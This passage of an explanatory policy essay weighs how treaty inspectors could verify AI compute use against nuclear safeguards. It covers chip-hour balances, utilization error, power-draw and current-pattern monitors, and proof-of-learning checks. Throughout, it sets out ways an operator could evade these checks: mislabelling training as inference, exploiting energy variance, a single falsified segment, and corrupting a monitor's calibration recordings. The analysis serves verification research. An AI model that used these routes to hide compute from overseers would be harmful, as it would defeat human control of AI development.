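The first line is almost exact, because it depends only on the number of accelerators and the length of the period. Unused chip-hours can't be stored, so there is no opening or closing inventory, and successive balances don't share an inventory error as they do at a reprocessing plant. The operator still has to divide the hours of a long training run correctly between periods, because one balance ends at the moment the next begins.

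### Why measurement error returns

The difficult entry is the declared work. If inspectors simply accept the operator's figure for each job, the operator can add the hours of a hidden job to those of an honest one. Inspectors therefore need their own estimate of how long the work should have taken. One method in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is

$$
\text{chip-hours} = \frac{\text{operations in the declared job}}{\text{peak operations per hour} \times \text{utilization}}
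$$

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves on useful work. It can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and how well engineers have written the code. For training, about 50% is common.

Suppose the whole hall spends ten days on one honestly declared training run, and inspectors assume a utilization of 50% when the real figure is 49%. They would expect the run to take 23,520,000 chip-hours, leaving 480,000 unexplained. An error of one percentage point has produced a discrepancy of 2%. Weather can also cause a discrepancy of about this size. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

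Assume, then, that the error on a ten-day balance has a standard deviation of 2%, or 480,000 chip-hours. The 300,000 unexplained chip-hours in the table would be nothing unusual. At the detection and false-alarm rates used for plutonium, the detectable loss is

$$
3.29 \times 480{,}000 \approx 1.58\ \text{million chip-hours}
$$

This equals about 6,600 accelerators running throughout the ten days, or 6.6% of the hall. Inspectors would also have to accept almost two false alarms a year.

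To compare 1.58 million chip-hours with a limit on training, one has to convert them to floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. Shavit puts the speed of Nvidia's H100 at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At full speed, the chip-hours would give 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 50% utilization they would give 2.8 × 10²⁴, slightly more than Google used to train PaLM. Newer accelerators are faster, and doubling the speed would double both figures.

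Whether that is too much depends on the treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposals to ban training above a fixed amount of computing. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. With a 2% error, a training run well above 10²⁴ FLOP could go unnoticed within one ten-day period, but a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take almost ten years at the same rate.

### What a small bias does in a year

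Inspectors could use the nuclear tests on a series of these balances. They could add up the unexplained hours, as with CUMUF, or use Page's test to look for a loss that begins partway through the year. The result would again depend on how much of the error is systematic. For 36 ten-day balances, the two extremes are:

| The 2% error | Detectable loss over the year | Accelerators running throughout | FLOP at 50% utilization |
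|---|---|---|---|
| Random and independent each time | 9.5 million chip-hours | 1,100 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| The same in every balance | 57 million chip-hours | 6,600 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

The second row is more realistic if the hall does similar work all year and inspectors keep using the same wrong utilization. An honest operator would then have 17 million unexplained chip-hours by the end of the year. A hidden job that ran on 2,000 accelerators all year would produce the same figures. The 10²⁶ FLOP in the last column is the level above which a US executive order temporarily required companies to report training runs.

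The equivalent of recalibrating a tank would be to run part of each declared job on trusted hardware and measure its utilization again. This would help if the jobs changed often and the errors were independent.

Assuming a high utilization makes it harder for an operator to pass off hidden work as inefficiency, but an honest operator with inefficient code would fail the balance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors could help such operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation. That might work between friendly governments, but between rivals it would mean giving the other side technical assistance.

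### Could a power meter do better?

Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies too much for inspectors to calculate the total work accurately from electricity use alone. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested Nvidia A100 chips and found that the energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25. Most of the variation came from the number format, but the values that the chip multiplied also changed the energy by a factor of nearly two.

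An operator can exploit this by doing the declared work on data that take little energy to process and using the energy saved for hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of jobs that did the same declared work and drew the same energy, although one job in each pair also did hidden work. In the largest case, the hidden work equalled 41% of what the chip could have done in that time. Their theoretical upper bound is 116%, which can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format than declared work.

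With more information, the bound could fall to 5.9%. This is close to the 6.6% from the example, although the 5.9% is a worst case and the 6.6% is a statistical threshold. But inspectors would have to re-run the declared work on their own hardware and know the clock speed of the operator's chips, which they currently have no reliable way to observe. The 5.9% also assumes that the hidden work is one of two kinds of model computation that the researchers had measured. So inspectors could hope for an error of about 2%, but only under conditions they can't yet create, and the tests covered single chips rather than a whole hall.

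### A false label leaves the balance intact

Now suppose the operator uses 10,000 accelerators for 60 days to train a forbidden model and declares the time as inference. That is 14.4 million chip-hours, or about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 50% utilization. The declared number of hours is correct, so the balance would close even with no measurement error. The false declaration hides the training, just as declaring plutonium that is no longer in the tank hides its removal.

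The operator can also exaggerate honest work, for example by declaring the same job twice or by submitting code with extra calculations that the chips never performed. Some exaggerations would look normal. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP may really take 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator who claimed to repeat calculations but didn't could use a third of the run's claimed computing for something else.

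A balance of use is therefore only as good as the checks on the declared jobs.

### Re-running samples of a training run

Shavit proposed that each accelerator should pause at random moments and store only a hash of the part of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in its memory. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. When inspectors later chose that chip, the operator would have to explain the hash with a transcript of the training run, containing its settings, its data in order, and a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the whole model).

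Repeating the entire run would take as much computing as the original. Inspectors instead pick some pairs of neighboring checkpoints, train from the earlier one on the declared data, and check whether the result is close to the later one. This method, called proof-of-learning, comes from earlier work by Jia and colleagues. If the job was really inference, or used different data, the operator would have to fabricate a transcript that passed this check.

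The number of chips to inspect depends on the limit on computing per training run. Shavit calculates how many inspections would give a 90% chance of detecting, within a month, a run that reaches at least twice the limit. An owner of 100,000 H100s that record model weights every ten days on average would need about 2,980 inspections a year if the limit were the computing used to train PaLM, and 60 a year if the limit were about 50 times higher.

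The operator must not know in advance which segments inspectors will choose. In *SciCheck* (2026), the person training the model first commits to hashes of all the checkpoints, and the segments are then chosen at random using a number generated after that commitment. This is like making a plant declare its tank contents before it sees the inspectors' results.

Random samples are good at finding widespread falsification. If 100 of a run's 10,000 segments are false, about 295 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But an operator may need only one false segment. To get around a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, it could report a run of 3 × 10²⁴ as three separate runs, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from verifiably random weights. The operator could then report one false segment that goes from random weights to a trained model,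 and 295 checks would have only a 3% chance of including it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore adds tests that take little compute and cover every segment, such as looking for an abrupt change in the weights.

Researchers have found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning method, and no version has been proven both secure and practical to run. Shavit suggests that inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, since the operator has to commit to a transcript without knowing them. Secret tests would deter cheating, but they are a weak basis for a treaty if states want to know exactly how well the tests work.

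Checkpoints are also large. A run of 100,000 steps that saved a five-terabyte checkpoint every 100 steps would produce 5,000 terabytes. Saving one every 1,000 steps would need a tenth of the space, but each check would have to repeat ten times as many steps. *OVIG* (2026) treats the interval as an adjustable trade-off between storage and recomputation, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how to recompute checkpoints that the operator didn't save.

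### When an honest repeat doesn't match

Two runs of the same job can give slightly different results even when the operator is honest. A chip rounds after each addition, so the order in which it adds numbers affects the answer. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that these differences can build up over a training run, so inspectors can't demand an exact match. They have to allow a tolerance, and an operator might hide something within it.

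This problem looks largely solved for inference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that most of the apparent randomness disappears if the operator records the type of chip, the model, the software, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduced every bit of the tested model computations from four types of Nvidia chip.

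When results are exact, a check either passes or fails. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random samples have about a 96% chance of including at least one false record. This would be a strong check on the 7.6 million chip-hours of inference in the example. Such checks don't yet cover training, which uses some operations whose order varies from run to run. Some software keeps the order the same, and some developers already prefer it, so exact checks on training may follow.

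Even if inspectors re-run a job and get an exact match, this shows only that the declared job gives the declared result. It doesn't show that the job took all the hours claimed for it, or that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors would need both to re-run jobs to test the labels and to use the balance to limit what the operator could do besides the labeled work.

### Recognizing training from outside

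Another approach is to measure the pattern of electrical current instead of the total energy. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded five-second samples. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Training is recognizable partly because the current drops briefly each time the chip updates the model.

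They also tried to disguise training as inference. The hardest disguise to detect mixed small updates with ordinary inference, and the software caught it 48–88% of the time when it had no earlier examples of it. Adding a rule to detect the brief drop in current raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%, so a cheat would need more chip-hours, making the hidden work harder to fit into a balance.

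*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reversed the approach. Its software was trained only on the declared work, to flag anything that didn't match. It flagged at least 99.9% of the samples that contained training, including disguised training. In a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

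One false alarm in 8.8 hours is very good for one chip, but 100,000 chips with such monitors would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could probably ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run should set off thousands of monitors at once, but nobody has tested this in a data hall. Kimpson's model was also tiny by current standards.

The recordings of declared work are also a weak point, like the calibration of a tank. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold. The monitor then failed to detect any of one kind of hidden training, without raising more false alarms. It still detected ordinary training, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors would have to control what the chip did during the recordings, as they tried to do when JNFL calibrated its tanks.

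### What the nuclear plants suggest about cost and design

At Tokai and Rokkasho, adding equipment late was expensive and sometimes impossible. For accelerators, some of the equipment is already in place, because H100s contain counters for operations, memory use and power. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that secure metering on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. If work began now, secure metering would be widespread sometime between 2032 and 2034.

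One advantage a data center has over a reprocessing plant is that its operator replaces accelerators every few years and can choose models with better security each time. The plant's pipes stay in place behind shielding for decades. The data center's racks and power cables may stay longer than its accelerators. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a few standard meters could measure a whole data center, but that precise measurements of each chip might require changing the server's design. Leaving room for probes in new servers would be cheap compared with rebuilding them later.

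Shared instruments were costly to authenticate at Rokkasho, and they are a bigger risk in a data center because the operator controls the software that reports the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that the operator could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work. Separate probes avoid this but need physical access, and probably inspectors on site. The IAEA could reserve its best gauges for the most important tanks at Rokkasho, but in a data center a hidden job could run on any rack, so inspectors with few probes would have to move them unpredictably.

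Commercial secrets are harder to protect with AI models than at a nuclear plant, because a competitor who copied a model's weights would have the product itself, while one who saw part of a plant's design would still have to build the plant. Shavit proposes a small cluster of accelerators that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The operator would load its secret data there, the cluster would run the checks, and inspectors would learn only the result. This resembles the double-sealed design papers at Rokkasho, except that both sides would have to trust the cluster's chips as well as its locks.

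User data is another problem, because inspectors can't re-run inference unless somebody has kept the users' requests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that storing them would add only about 0.01% to the cost, but some customers pay for services that keep no data. Suggested compromises include deleting the data after a few days and letting large customers keep their own records.

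None of this necessarily rules out an agreement. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which was surely more sensitive than the location of a data center. Baker found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and recommends starting with a partial system that governments can expand. Cost will matter at every stage. Shavit thinks operators would accept a 1% increase in training costs much more readily than a 20% increase.

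### Does it help that everything is already digital?

Data centers are arguably easier to account for than reprocessing plants. Their computers already record when each job starts and stops and which chips it uses. Inspectors don't have to send samples through pipes or wait for laboratory results. The biggest advantage is that they can repeat a calculation months later if the operator has kept the inputs, whereas they can't repeat a measurement of a plutonium solution that has moved to the next tank.

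The case against relies on the same records, because an operator can falsify them as easily as produce them. A plant operator who falsifies readings has to make them agree from tank to tank, because plutonium doesn't disappear. Computing has no such conservation law, and the same job can take many more or many fewer chip-hours depending on how well somebody wrote the code. An operator could also hide work inside an honest-looking job. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes secure processors that would issue receipts for each job, but lists as an open problem how to stop somebody from hiding extra computing in what is supposedly training data.

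The digital records are an advantage when an operator mostly wants to comply. If a state is determined to cheat, the records have to be checked, and researchers have so far tested ways of doing that mainly on single chips and small models.

There could also be less time to detect a violation. A state that took plutonium would still need a week or more to turn it into metal components, but a trained model is ready to use when the run ends, and someone can copy it without leaving a trace. At 50% utilization, the 6,600 accelerators that could escape notice in a ten-day balance would reach the strictest proposed limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, in about three and a half days. They would need 35 days to reach a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, enough time for three balances before the model was finished.
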